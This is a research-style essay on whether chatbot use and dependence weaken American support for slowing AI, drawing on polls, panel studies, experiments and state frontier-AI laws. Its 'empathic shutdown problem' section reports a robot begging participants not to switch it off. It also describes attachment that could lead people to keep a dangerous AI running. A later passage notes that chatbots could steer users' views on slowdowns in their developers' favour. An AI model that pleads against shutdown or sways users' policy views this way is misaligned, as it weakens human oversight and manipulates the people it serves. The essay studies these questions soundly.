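Even so, the Pew shares give a rough idea of how much smaller the strongly dependent group is than the user base. Of the 49% of American adults who use chatbots, half use them daily, a third several times a day or more, and one in twelve almost constantly. If almost constant use indicates strong dependence, about 11 million of some 130 million adult users are strongly dependent. Adding the 4% of adults who use chatbots for companionship would double that to one user in six if nobody belonged to both groups. But heavy AI users in the British sample were far more likely to seek companionship from AI,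 so the overlap is probably large and the true figure nearer one in twelve.

In the opening section's illustration, a fifth of users were dependent and 2.5% of adults turned against a slowdown. If one in twelve users are dependent, that share falls to about 1%. If the third who use a chatbot several times a day all count as dependent, it rises to about 4%, which may be barely large enough for a poll to detect.

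These figures count how often people use chatbots, which is a poor measure of how much they need them. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month, about how to answer a letter from the immigration office, may need it more than someone who chats all day. Always-on agents make frequency an even worse measure, because a person whose agent sorts their inbox can rely on it heavily while typing almost nothing. Pew also surveyed only adults, which leaves out teenagers, who are among the keenest users of companion chatbots and will be voting within a few years. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between.

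### The empathic shutdown problem

Some researchers worry mainly that attachment to AI could make people unwilling to shut it down. AI safety researchers have long discussed the shutdown problem, which is whether an advanced AI system would let people turn it off. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called the empathic shutdown problem, which is whether people who feel empathy for an AI companion would be willing to shut it down even if they believed it was dangerous. Users might keep such an AI running even if it did not resist being turned off. The paper compares this to families who shield a relative who has committed a crime.

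Knox and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence. In a 2018 experiment, a small humanoid robot begged some participants not to switch it off. Those participants left it on more often than people whose robot didn't object, and many said they did so out of compassion. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that the company's LaMDA chatbot feared being turned off. He sought a lawyer for it and went public, and Google fired him. Both cases show that a machine's pleas can move people, but the robot was harmless and Lemoine was one man, so neither shows that people would protect a system they thought dangerous. Knox and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

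In Kirk's trial, participants who used a warmer version of a chatbot for four weeks were about five points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious than those who used a colder one. A single conversation made no clear difference, and most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. But if regular use makes people more likely to think a chatbot has feelings, more of them may come to see switching it off as cruel.

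This matters more for a slowdown if the policy withdraws models people already use, which a pause on training would not do. Some users were angry when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its main menu in 2025, which suggests that attached users would protest a government order to withdraw a model. Officials or company executives would still make the decision, and they may not share the users' feelings. Attached users would have to persuade or frighten them, as any other small interest group would.

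### Which kind could turn political

Emotional attachment is the most intense kind of dependence, but it gives people little reason to oppose a slowdown. An attached user wants a particular companion to stay as it is, and the usual threat to that is an update. When the company behind Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play, users reacted with sadness and signs of distress. Slower development of new models might mean fewer such changes, so some attached users could even prefer it. They would strongly oppose an order to shut down existing models, but there are few of them.

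Compulsive users are likely to have mixed feelings. Knox and colleagues use the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now and also wants to quit. In the Elon survey, 20% of companion users had asked an AI whether their own use of AI was healthy or dependent, which suggests a fair number have doubts. These users may welcome limits they can't set for themselves. Habitual users are much more numerous and would complain if chatbots became unavailable, but they have little reason to organise if they can go back to a search engine.

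The remaining kind, functional reliance, is common and tied to people's income. Its political force is limited because people who rely on a tool rarely care which one it is, so they have no particular product to defend. One Elon respondent said, "I would drop the AI tool I use now for a better one." Not everyone who relies on AI at work wants to defend it, either, since many use it because their employer insists. In a fight over restrictions, the employer would have more to lose and better lobbyists. Functional reliance would be most likely to produce opposition among people who chose the tool themselves and earn their living with it, such as freelancers and owners of small firms, and only if a slowdown made the tool they already have more expensive, worse or harder to get.

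## How users and non-users differ in polls

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a national survey. In the summer wave, 71% of Americans who had not used AI in the past month said that the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. That wave surveyed 1,320 US adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, nearly all of whom had also answered the first wave in February and March.

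The survey asked how often people had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Non-users answered "never" (21% of adults), light users answered "once or twice" or "a few times" (45%), and heavy users answered "many times" or "almost every day" (34%). A heavy user may not use chatbots much, since reading the AI summaries above search results could count as interacting with AI.

| Summer 2026 | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
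| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI's impact on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI's impact on privacy will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
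| Opposes new data centres in the area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are the least likely to say that the government has done too much to regulate AI, the opposite of what would be expected if chatbot use turned people against regulation. About 2% of all adults are heavy users who say this, a smaller share than the non-users who do. Non-users may have thought less about their answers, since 47% of them had heard little or nothing about AI. Some of them probably dislike government rules of any kind.

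Heavy users are more likely than non-users to think that the government has done about the right amount to regulate AI. The United States has few AI-specific rules, so some people who give that answer would presumably resist new ones. Including those who say "too much", 35% of heavy users and 28% of non-users see no need for more regulation. That difference is real but small compared with the gap between the parties. In the same wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little".

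The seven-point gap between heavy and light users could be due to chance. Weighting makes the survey less precise, and its design effect of 1.67 means that the variance is 1.67 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. On that basis, the standard error is 2.8 points for the 483 heavy users and 2.5 points for the 583 light users. The gap has a standard error of 3.75 points and a 95% margin of about 7.4, so the true gap could be anywhere from just below zero to about 14 points.

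In the first wave, in February and March, 60% of heavy users and 70% of light users said "too little". That ten-point gap has a margin of error of about seven points if the design effect was similar, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the two waves surveyed mostly the same people, so the second is not an independent confirmation of the first. A gap of some size probably exists, and it did not widen over those four months.

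### Where heavy users stand apart

Among non-users, 54% expect AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that this gap remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI did not predict a less negative outlook after accounting for use.

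That 25-point gap in expectations comes with a gap of only eight points on regulation, so most people who are relaxed about AI in general still want more rules for it. The reason may be that heavy users are hopeful about only some of AI's effects. On education, 44% of heavy users expect a positive impact, compared with 14% of non-users. On medical research, which only the first wave covered, the figures were 72% and 31%. On jobs and privacy, heavy users are as pessimistic as everyone else.

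Heavy AI users don't seem to feel safer at work than non-users either. In the first wave, 31% of heavy users and 26% of non-users worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Many non-users don't work, though, and among people with jobs the figures are roughly 42% and 46%. Workers who rely on AI to keep up may also be well placed to see how much of their job it can do.

Other surveys fit this pattern. In the Rutgers survey of July 2026, 48% of people who used AI every day said they were worried about it, compared with 50% of all adults. Daily users were 27% of the sample, so about 51% of the other respondents must have been worried, a gap of around three points. Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* reports that both regular users and novices endorsed a set of proposed rules. More than 70% of Americans wanted one of these, a right to deal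 with a human instead of an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings. That result is weaker evidence about support for slowing frontier AI, because someone can want a human doctor and still want more advanced models.

Heavy users do not appear to be more optimistic because they understand AI better, so their optimism is weak evidence that the rest of the public will come round as it learns more. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said that they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But on a test of 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, and found that those who knew more about AI were more likely to agree that it requires regulation.

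### What wider use would do to the total

The Annenberg figures allow a rough calculation of what would happen as use spreads. The national total is the average of the three groups, weighted by their size:

0.21 × 71 + 0.45 × 70 + 0.34 × 63 ≈ 68%

If every American adult became a heavy user and answered as heavy users do today, the share who want more regulation would fall five points, to 63%. With the first wave's figure for heavy users, it would fall eight points, to 60%. Either way, a clear majority would still want more regulation.

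The share of adults saying "too little" would fall below half only if heavy users changed their views. Suppose heavy users doubled to 68% of adults and about 70% of everyone else still said "too little". The other 32% of adults would contribute 22 points to the total, so heavy users would have to contribute fewer than 28. For that to happen, the share of them saying "too little" would have to drop from 63% to about 41%.

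A 22-point drop would be very large. The biggest change between the two waves on any of the survey's AI questions was a 12-point rise in opposition to local data centres. Among heavy users, opposition rose from 48% to 60% and support fell from 26% to 17%. Heavy users' views of AI can therefore change quickly, but on this question they moved against the industry, along with the rest of the country.

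Even if people who take up AI come to think like existing users, this calculation is uncertain because frequency of use is a rough measure. The share of heavy users fell from 38% to 34% between the two waves, even though the survey questioned almost the same people and AI use was spreading nationally. Some people may have used AI less during the summer, while others probably gave a careless answer in one of the waves. Careless answers put some light users in the heavy group and vice versa, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. The true gap on regulation may therefore be a little wider than the measured one.

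The heavy group could also include a much smaller group that is far less likely to say "too little". The previous section's narrowest estimate of strong dependence was the 4% of adults who use a chatbot almost constantly. If they all fall within Annenberg's 34%, and the other heavy users answer as light users do, with 70% saying "too little", then the heavy group's 63% average would mean that only about one in ten of the almost constant users say "too little". The survey can't rule this out, and an advocate of the argument could fairly point to it.

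Even then, growth in this group would shift opinion slowly. Each additional percentage point of adults who joined the group and adopted its views would lower the national total by about 0.6 points, so doubling the group from 4% to 8% of adults would lower it by two to three points. The national effect would be large only if almost constant use became common, which is possible if always-on agents spread.

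### A poll that seems to show the opposite

Another poll from the same season found very different views among heavy users. Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 adults online on 27–30 May for the Washington AI Network, a forum for people from government, business and research. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) focuses on the 18% who use AI several times a day. Asked whose judgement on regulating AI they trusted more, 44% of these users chose the chief executive of an AI company and 34% chose their own member of Congress. Two-thirds of them supported a local AI data centre.

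The result on trust is weaker than it looks. The heaviest users chose Congress as often as all adults did (34%), but fewer of them were unsure (22% against 40%), and more chose the chief executive, whom 26% of all adults chose. The group also contains only about 270 people, so the chief executive's ten-point lead over Congress has a margin of error of at least ten points.

Trusting an AI company's chief executive also does not make someone an opponent of a slowdown. Amodei, who runs one of these companies, called for a slower race less than four months after this poll. Heavy users do not seem especially hostile to the federal government. In the first Annenberg Public Policy Center wave, 57% of them thought it should take the lead over the states in regulating AI, compared with 38% of non-users. Many non-users were unsure, and the question did not offer companies as an option.

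The result on data centres is harder to reconcile, because 60% of Annenberg's heavy users opposed them and only 17% were in favour. Morning Consult's heavy users may be a more extreme group, but that can't explain the whole difference. Almost-daily users make up 47% of Annenberg's heavy group. If two-thirds of them supported a local data centre, they alone would bring the group's support to 31%, nearly twice the actual 17%. Even if every supporter in the group used AI almost every day, support among almost-daily users could not exceed about 36%.

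The size of the heaviest-use group varies widely with the question. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 11% of adults used AI tools several times a day in April. In a February Pew Research Center survey, 16% said they used chatbots several times a day or more, and 36% said they "interact with" AI that often. Morning Consult's 18% could be a slightly different set of people from any of these, and the Washington AI Network's release describes them as "daily users" in some places and as people who use AI "several times a day" in others.

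The samples differ too. Annenberg used a panel that its pollster had recruited at random. Morning Consult's respondents answered online, and the release does not describe random recruitment. People who volunteer for online surveys may be keener on technology than average, and a few rush through by agreeing with everything. Someone who does that will report using AI constantly and also favour data centres, which creates a link between the two that doesn't exist in the wider population. The release doesn't show whether this happened, and Morning Consult provides its full crosstabs only to journalists who ask for them.

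Wording probably explains much of the rest, because the two polls also disagree about the public as a whole. In Morning Consult's poll, 34% of all adults supported a local data centre and 47% opposed one. In Annenberg's a few weeks later, 14% were in favour and 61% against, with 25% choosing neither. Other pollsters got different answers again:

- Navigator Research polled 1,000 registered voters in December 2025. According to its *Views of AI and data centers*, 36% supported a local data centre, 32% opposed one and 32% were unsure.
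- Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) found 62% against building more of them in the country and 38% in favour, in a poll that ended the day before Morning Consult's began.
- When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one without AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative came with safeguards, 38% did.

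Morning Consult also asked the question with a package of subsidised internet, lower electricity bills, 500 local jobs, school funding and environmental guarantees, and support among all adults rose from 34% to 50%. The release doesn't specify whether the two-thirds figure for heavy users came before or after the package was offered. It is more likely to come from the question without the package, because the release describes heavy users' answers as 20 to 40 points away from the country's on nearly every question, and two-thirds is 33 points above 34% but only 17 above 50%.

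The poll's sponsor is another reason for caution. The Washington AI Network published the poll on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The release does not say that these companies paid for the poll. Sponsors may influence which questions an organisation asks and which results it puts first, though they can't change respondents' answers. Concern about data centres was also described as "movable", a word few neutral pollsters would use.

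Annenberg's survey is the better guide to what American heavy users think, because it has a random sample and published tables. The Morning Consult poll still suggests that there may be a small group of enthusiasts who feel closer to the AI companies than to the government. Taken at face value, the poll implies that about 12% of adults both use AI several times a day and would welcome a data centre nearby.

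### Regulation is not slowdown

None of these questions asked whether AI should slow down. People can want more regulation or oppose a local data centre without wanting a slowdown, though fewer data centres would mean less computing power for training. Navigator Research found that people's main worries about data centres were energy use and higher bills.

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 66% of voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models and 21% preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's. When the only options were a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The institute did not report these answers by frequency of AI use, so heavy users may differ from other voters more on a ban than on standards.

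No pollster seems to have published support for a pause, or opinions on the pace of AI, broken down by how often people use chatbots. That breakdown would be the most useful evidence for judging the argument about dependence. If support for a pause varies with use as little as demand for regulation does, wider use would barely change it. But support for a pause may depend more on what people expect from AI. Someone who thinks AI will be good for the country has a reason to want more of it sooner, even if they also want rules.

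As a rough calculation, suppose that support for a pause is 14 points lower among light users than among non-users, and 25 points lower among heavy users, the same gaps as in negative expectations. If 67% of all adults support a pause, as in Verasight's 2025 poll, then support would be about 82% among non-users, 68% among light users and 57% among heavy users. If everyone became a heavy user, overall support would fall by ten points but remain a majority. If overall support is instead 51%, as Rethink Priorities measured in 2023, support among heavy users would be 41%, and universal heavy use would leave a pause without a majority. On these assumptions, heavier chatbot use would reduce support for a pause, but whether a majority remained would depend on the initial level of support.

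The published totals limit how far users can differ. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, about 80% of voters preferred careful development, and 48% used AI at least once a month. Even if the other 20% were all monthly users, the remaining 28 points of that 48% would have preferred careful development, which is at least 58% of monthly users. Pew Research Center found in February that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Even if all of that 2% used chatbots, they would make up only about 4% of chatbot users. Many users may be content with the current pace, though, which 19% of all adults called about right.

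Chatbot use falls steeply with age, so comparing age groups gives an indirect test of whether users and non-users differ on the pace of AI. According to Pew Research Center, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in every age group, between 61% and 65% think AI is advancing too quickly. If only chatbot use affected these opinions, a 43-point difference in use would produce at most a four-point difference in opinion, which implies a gap of no more than about nine points between users and non-users. But age affects opinions in other ways. Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society, and that pessimism could offset a more relaxed attitude among the chatbot users in their age group.

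Evidence from other groups is mixed. Asian American adults are the heaviest chatbot users in Pew's survey. Roughly half use chatbots daily, compared with a quarter or less of White, Black and Hispanic adults, and they are more optimistic about AI. Yet about six in ten or more say AI is advancing too quickly, much like White and Hispanic adults. An Economist/YouGov poll at the end of May found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults (YouGov 2026). This fits the dependence argument, since younger adults use chatbots more, but majorities of every age group in that poll thought AI was moving too quickly.

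Pew already has the data to replace these indirect tests with a direct one. Its February survey asked 2,605 chatbot users and 2,502 non-users about the pace of AI. Each group has a margin of error of 2.2 points, so comparing them would detect any gap larger than about three points.

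## Whether using chatbots changes opinions about AI policy

The argument about dependence assumes that chatbots change people's minds, because its fourth premise is that people who see a slowdown as a loss turn against it. Even a direct comparison of users and non-users would not show whether this happens. That would require tracking opinion as people start using chatbots, either across the whole country or, better, in the same individuals.

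### The familiarity hypothesis and its rival

According to the familiarity hypothesis, people resist a technology while it is new and accept it once it is part of ordinary life. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey study of American attitudes, applies this idea to chatbots, proposing that experience with ChatGPT makes people less concerned about AI and more willing to support its further development. If the hypothesis is right, support for a slowdown could erode even if few people come to depend on chatbots, since someone can become less worried about AI simply because nothing bad has happened to them.

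The rival idea is that using chatbots teaches people what is wrong with them. Someone who has never tried one may have only a vague idea of what it does. After a year of use, she knows that it invents references, and she may have started to wonder how much of her job it could do.

If familiarity brings acceptance, concern about AI should fall as use spreads, and fall fastest among young adults, who use chatbots most. New users' support for restrictions should drop in the months after they start. If use instead teaches people about chatbots' faults, concern should rise, young adults' opinions should worsen before older adults' do, and trust should decline with long use even if it rose at first. Both ideas could be partly right, because a person can grow more confident in a tool while growing more suspicious of the companies that make it.

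### What happened as use spread

Americans' opinion of AI improved from 2023 to 2025 as ChatGPT use grew, which is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis, but it worsened by 2026 while use kept growing. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey series run with Bentley University, shows that the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. According to Pew Research Center, the share of adults who had used ChatGPT was 18% in 2023, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Growing use therefore cannot be the main cause of both changes in opinion.

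The rival idea fits young adults better. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, so their views were already worsening while the country as a whole was still becoming more positive about AI. From 2025 to 2026, the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

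Americans nevertheless came to think better of AI's abilities. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI performed worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Familiarity may well have contributed. But a higher opinion of AI's abilities need not make people want more of it sooner. An accountant who decides that AI gives sound financial advice may become keener on a slowdown, for fear of losing work.

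Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Its pollsters called random phone numbers, so AI enthusiasts could not volunteer for the sample. The share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, while the share who expected more good fell from 38% to 34% and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. If people with no opinion were forming their first one as AI entered their lives, more of them seem to have decided against it than for it. The share who said that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests also rose, from 37% to 47%.

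The Rutgers survey, which questioned Americans online in three waves between October 2024 and August 2026, shows the steepest rise in use and also a rise in anger about AI.

| Pollster | Period | Use | Opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 2024 to 2026 | Use chatbots: 33% to 49% | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI: 62% to 67% |
| Quinnipiac University | April 2025 to March 2026 | Have used AI for research: 37% to 51% | Government not doing enough to regulate AI: 69% to 74% |
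| Rutgers | October 2024 to August 2026 | Use AI: 50% to 72% | Angry about AI: 19% to 30% |

Of these opinions, demand for regulation is the closest to support for a slowdown, and it rose by five points. If the earlier Quinnipiac poll was about as precise as the later one, which had a margin of error of 3.3 points, the rise is only just larger than chance would explain. A large fall is very unlikely, though, and if the argument about dependence were right, we would expect one in a year when so many people took up AI. There is no comparable trend for opinion on the pace of development, because Pew's figure comes from a single poll.

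### Why trends and crosstabs can't settle the cause

A change in opinion between two polls reflects everything that happened between them. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026 the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. The obvious explanation is that the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, which had nothing to do with chatbots. Yet in the national totals, these shifts appear as a five-point rise in distrust alongside a 16-point rise in chatbot use.

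Alarming events such as the Hugging Face break-in can also hide the effect of chatbot use on opinion. If events between 2025 and 2026 had raised the share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI by 12 points, and growing familiarity had lowered it by four, Gallup would have recorded the eight-point rise that it did, and the familiarity hypothesis would still be true. So the recent trends show that familiarity has not outweighed everything else, but they can't show that it has no effect.

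Changes in who counts as a user also make the figures harder to compare. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which would include someone who tried one once and gave up, whereas the 2026 figure is for people who say they use them. Regular use may therefore have grown by more than the 16 points in the table. The mix of users changes too, because many early users were enthusiasts, while later ones include office workers whose employer installed an assistant without asking them. If those workers were already more worried about AI than earlier users, the average user becomes more worried even though nobody has changed their mind.

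Crosstabs compare people who have lived through the same events, but selection effects can bias the comparison. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI that could feel and perceive. Heavier users of generative AI were more opposed to banning such systems. This is some of the better evidence for the argument about dependence, because banning a kind of AI is closer to a slowdown than what most poll questions cover. But people who were already excited about AI had reason both to use it and to oppose a ban.

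More elaborate statistics do not remove this problem. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a German government survey of 1,506 people from June 2023 with a Bayesian network, a model of which answers depend on which others. The survey covered exposure to AI through the media, friends and people's own searching, but not chatbot use. The researchers let opinions about AI depend on exposure, but not the reverse. That may be a sensible assumption, but it means the analysis could not have shown that people who dislike AI avoid reading about it.

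### Following the same people

A panel survey avoids part of the selection problem by questioning the same people repeatedly and comparing each person's answers over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 Americans in both its spring and summer waves of 2026, 93% of the spring participants. Among them, the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to +7.1). The share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1).

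These figures show that individuals turned against data centres, and that the change did not come from the pollster reaching different people. They don't show whether chatbot use contributed, because Annenberg reported the changes for the whole panel and not separately for people who started using AI, stopped or carried on as before. It does report results by level of use within each wave, but it sorted people into those groups again each time, so a group may contain different people from one wave to the next.

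That re-sorting can falsely suggest that using AI reassures people and avoiding it alarms them. Between spring and summer, the share of non-users who expected AI to harm the country rose from 46% to 54%, while it fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users. But non-users also grew from 16% to 21% of adults, since some people who had reported using AI in the spring reported no use in the summer. If about 80% of those extra five points were pessimists, the non-user figure would have risen to 54% even if none of the original non-users had changed their minds. Their departure would also have lowered the share of pessimists among the remaining users. On that account, people's opinions changed their use of AI, not the reverse.

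Annenberg could test this by publishing the change in opinion among people whose use rose, but the answer would be imprecise. The margin of error on the change in demand for regulation was 3.7 points with 1,241 people, and it would be about 18 points with 50 people who had just taken up AI. A panel would need roughly 1,000 new users to match Annenberg's precision for the whole public. Four months is also a short time for people to become dependent on chatbots.

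Smaller studies have followed users for longer or more closely, but they measured attitudes to AI itself, not to AI policy. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which bears most directly on the fourth premise, surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose, while their negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17 on the researchers' scale and their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65. If dependence made people defend AI, their positive attitudes should have strengthened as their negative ones weakened.

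This suggests that dependence could make people indifferent, which neither idea predicts. Indifferent users would campaign neither for nor against a slowdown, so a slowdown could lose its keenest supporters without gaining many opponents. The study can only raise this possibility, because it had 114 people and no comparison group, and the mood of the whole country may have shifted over the same year.

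Other studies suggest that confidence in the tool grows quickly and then becomes more selective. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they had. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tracked students learning to use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. After an introductory lecture, 49% trusted it more and 17% trusted it less. Falls in trust became more common with extended use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found over three waves that people came to see AI as more reliable, but their average rating of the safety of their data fell from 5.5 to 4.9 between the second and third waves.

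People can learn that a chatbot is useful and that it has faults without changing what they want the government to do. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users think chatbots help their productivity, yet most of the public thinks AI is advancing too quickly.

### Experiments

An experiment can isolate the effect of chatbot use, because people are randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not, and both groups are exposed to the same news. In the closest published test, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues put 680 US adults into groups of five on a simulated social media site in January 2025. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups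 had no AI, and others had one of four AI tools. One tool was a chat assistant in a side window, which 94% of the people given it used at least once.

Participants answered the same questions about AI before and after a half-hour session, which some spent with a chat assistant and others without AI. Compared with people who had no AI, those with the assistant became 0.41 points more comfortable with AI on social media, on a five-point scale, and 0.26 points more inclined to believe that AI-generated content is accurate. The assistant had no measurable effect on their agreement that AI should be regulated "to prevent misuse and ensure ethical use", which changed by −0.003 points.

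In the researchers' statistical model, agreement with regulation fell by about 0.28 points between the two questionnaires even for the baseline participant, who had no AI tool. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have attributed that fall to the chatbot.

The estimated effect on support for regulation was close to zero (−0.003), but the confidence interval runs from −0.24 to +0.24, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible. The question was also easy to agree with, since few people favour misuse, and someone who still wants AI regulated after a pleasant half hour with a chatbot might be less keen on a pause. Most participants had probably used a chatbot before, so the study tested the effect of a little extra use rather than of taking up AI for the first time.

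Chatbots might also change opinions by discussing policy with users, even those who don't depend on them. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading AI models. Three-quarters discussed a set of policy proposals, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about chatbots, such as how human-like they should be and which sources they should use, and none were about slowing AI development.

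Among people who discussed the chatbot proposals, 44% said the conversation had changed their views. The average answer moved by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that is the normal variation when people answer a question twice. Opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens had debated the same proposals after reading balanced briefings and questioning experts. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern among people who had talked with a chatbot about travel, so the shift came from discussing the issue with a chatbot rather than merely using one.

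That finding implies that chatbot use could weaken support for a slowdown. People will ask chatbots whether AI should slow down, and the companies that train those chatbots have a stake in the answer. So far the six models, each from a competing developer, have had similar effects, and their influence resembles that of an informed debate, but developers are not obliged to keep it that way. Chatbots could also increase support for a slowdown by fairly explaining the case for one to people who had never heard it.

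Longer trials have measured what people want from chatbots but not their views on AI policy. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial with the same design as the one by Fang and colleagues. When participants had to discuss personal topics, about 43% of their conversations became requests for emotional support, compared with about 10% among people free to choose any topic. In some conditions, participants came to prefer AI over other sources of help with personal matters. This preference is an early step towards emotional attachment, but whether it would change anyone's view of a pause is unknown.

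### The study that is missing

No published experiment seems to have given people a chatbot and then measured their support for slowing AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans that measured support for policies to slow AI development and to ban certain advanced forms of it. Researchers could reuse those questions in such an experiment, along with one about a pause.

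To test whether using chatbots changes opinions about AI policy, researchers could recruit adults who don't use chatbots, ask their views, and offer a free subscription and help getting started to a randomly chosen half. Six months later, they would ask everyone again. The offer would have to come from a university rather than an AI company, and the policy questions would have to be mixed with questions on other subjects, so that participants don't guess the purpose and answer out of gratitude.

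Such a study would need about 750 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference in support for a pause, which is the gap Annenberg found between heavy and light users on regulation. But many non-users don't want to start. If only half of the people offered a subscription used it, the difference between the two halves would shrink to 3.5 points, and the study would need about 3,000 people in each.

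Starting to use a chatbot is also different from fearing its loss, so the researchers would need a second experiment with people who already rely on one. They would pay a random half to go without it for a month, then ask everyone about a pause. If the fourth premise is right, the people who went without would find it hard and be less willing to support a pause than those who kept their chatbot, at least when the question did not make clear that existing products would stay. Some might instead find that they managed well.

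## What each slowdown proposal would forbid

The wording of each proposal determines whether existing chatbots would stay available. A developer can keep running a chatbot's current model, fine-tune it (train it a little further to correct or extend what it does) or replace it with a new one. A rule can forbid one of these and allow the other two. A promise that existing products will stay available may therefore cover the current version of a chatbot but not its next upgrade.

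### Transparency and audit laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly identical laws on frontier models. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations and put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The first, *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), requires these larger developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

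California's AI safety law does not stop a developer from running, fine-tuning or replacing a model. Developers can publish the required report when they release the model, and a system card, the technical document that labs already publish at launch, counts as the report. A company that finishes its paperwork on time need not delay a release. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as building evidence for later regulation "without freezing" the technology.

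These laws are not strictly slowdowns, because their sponsors did not intend to delay anything. But a voter who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI more may have such a law in mind, and would lose nothing from it as a chatbot user.

Illinois went further than the other two states. From January 2028, large developers must have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Those that break the law face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

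New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act, comes a little closer to restricting models. *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the final wording, requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company's framework commits it to hold back any model that fails a certain test and it releases one anyway, the state could fine it on the same scale as Illinois. This makes a voluntary promise to pause enforceable, but the company writes the promise and can delete it later if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

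The same act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a statement of their owners and contacts and paid a share of the regulator's costs. Although this is formally a ban on operation, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. A year of those fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

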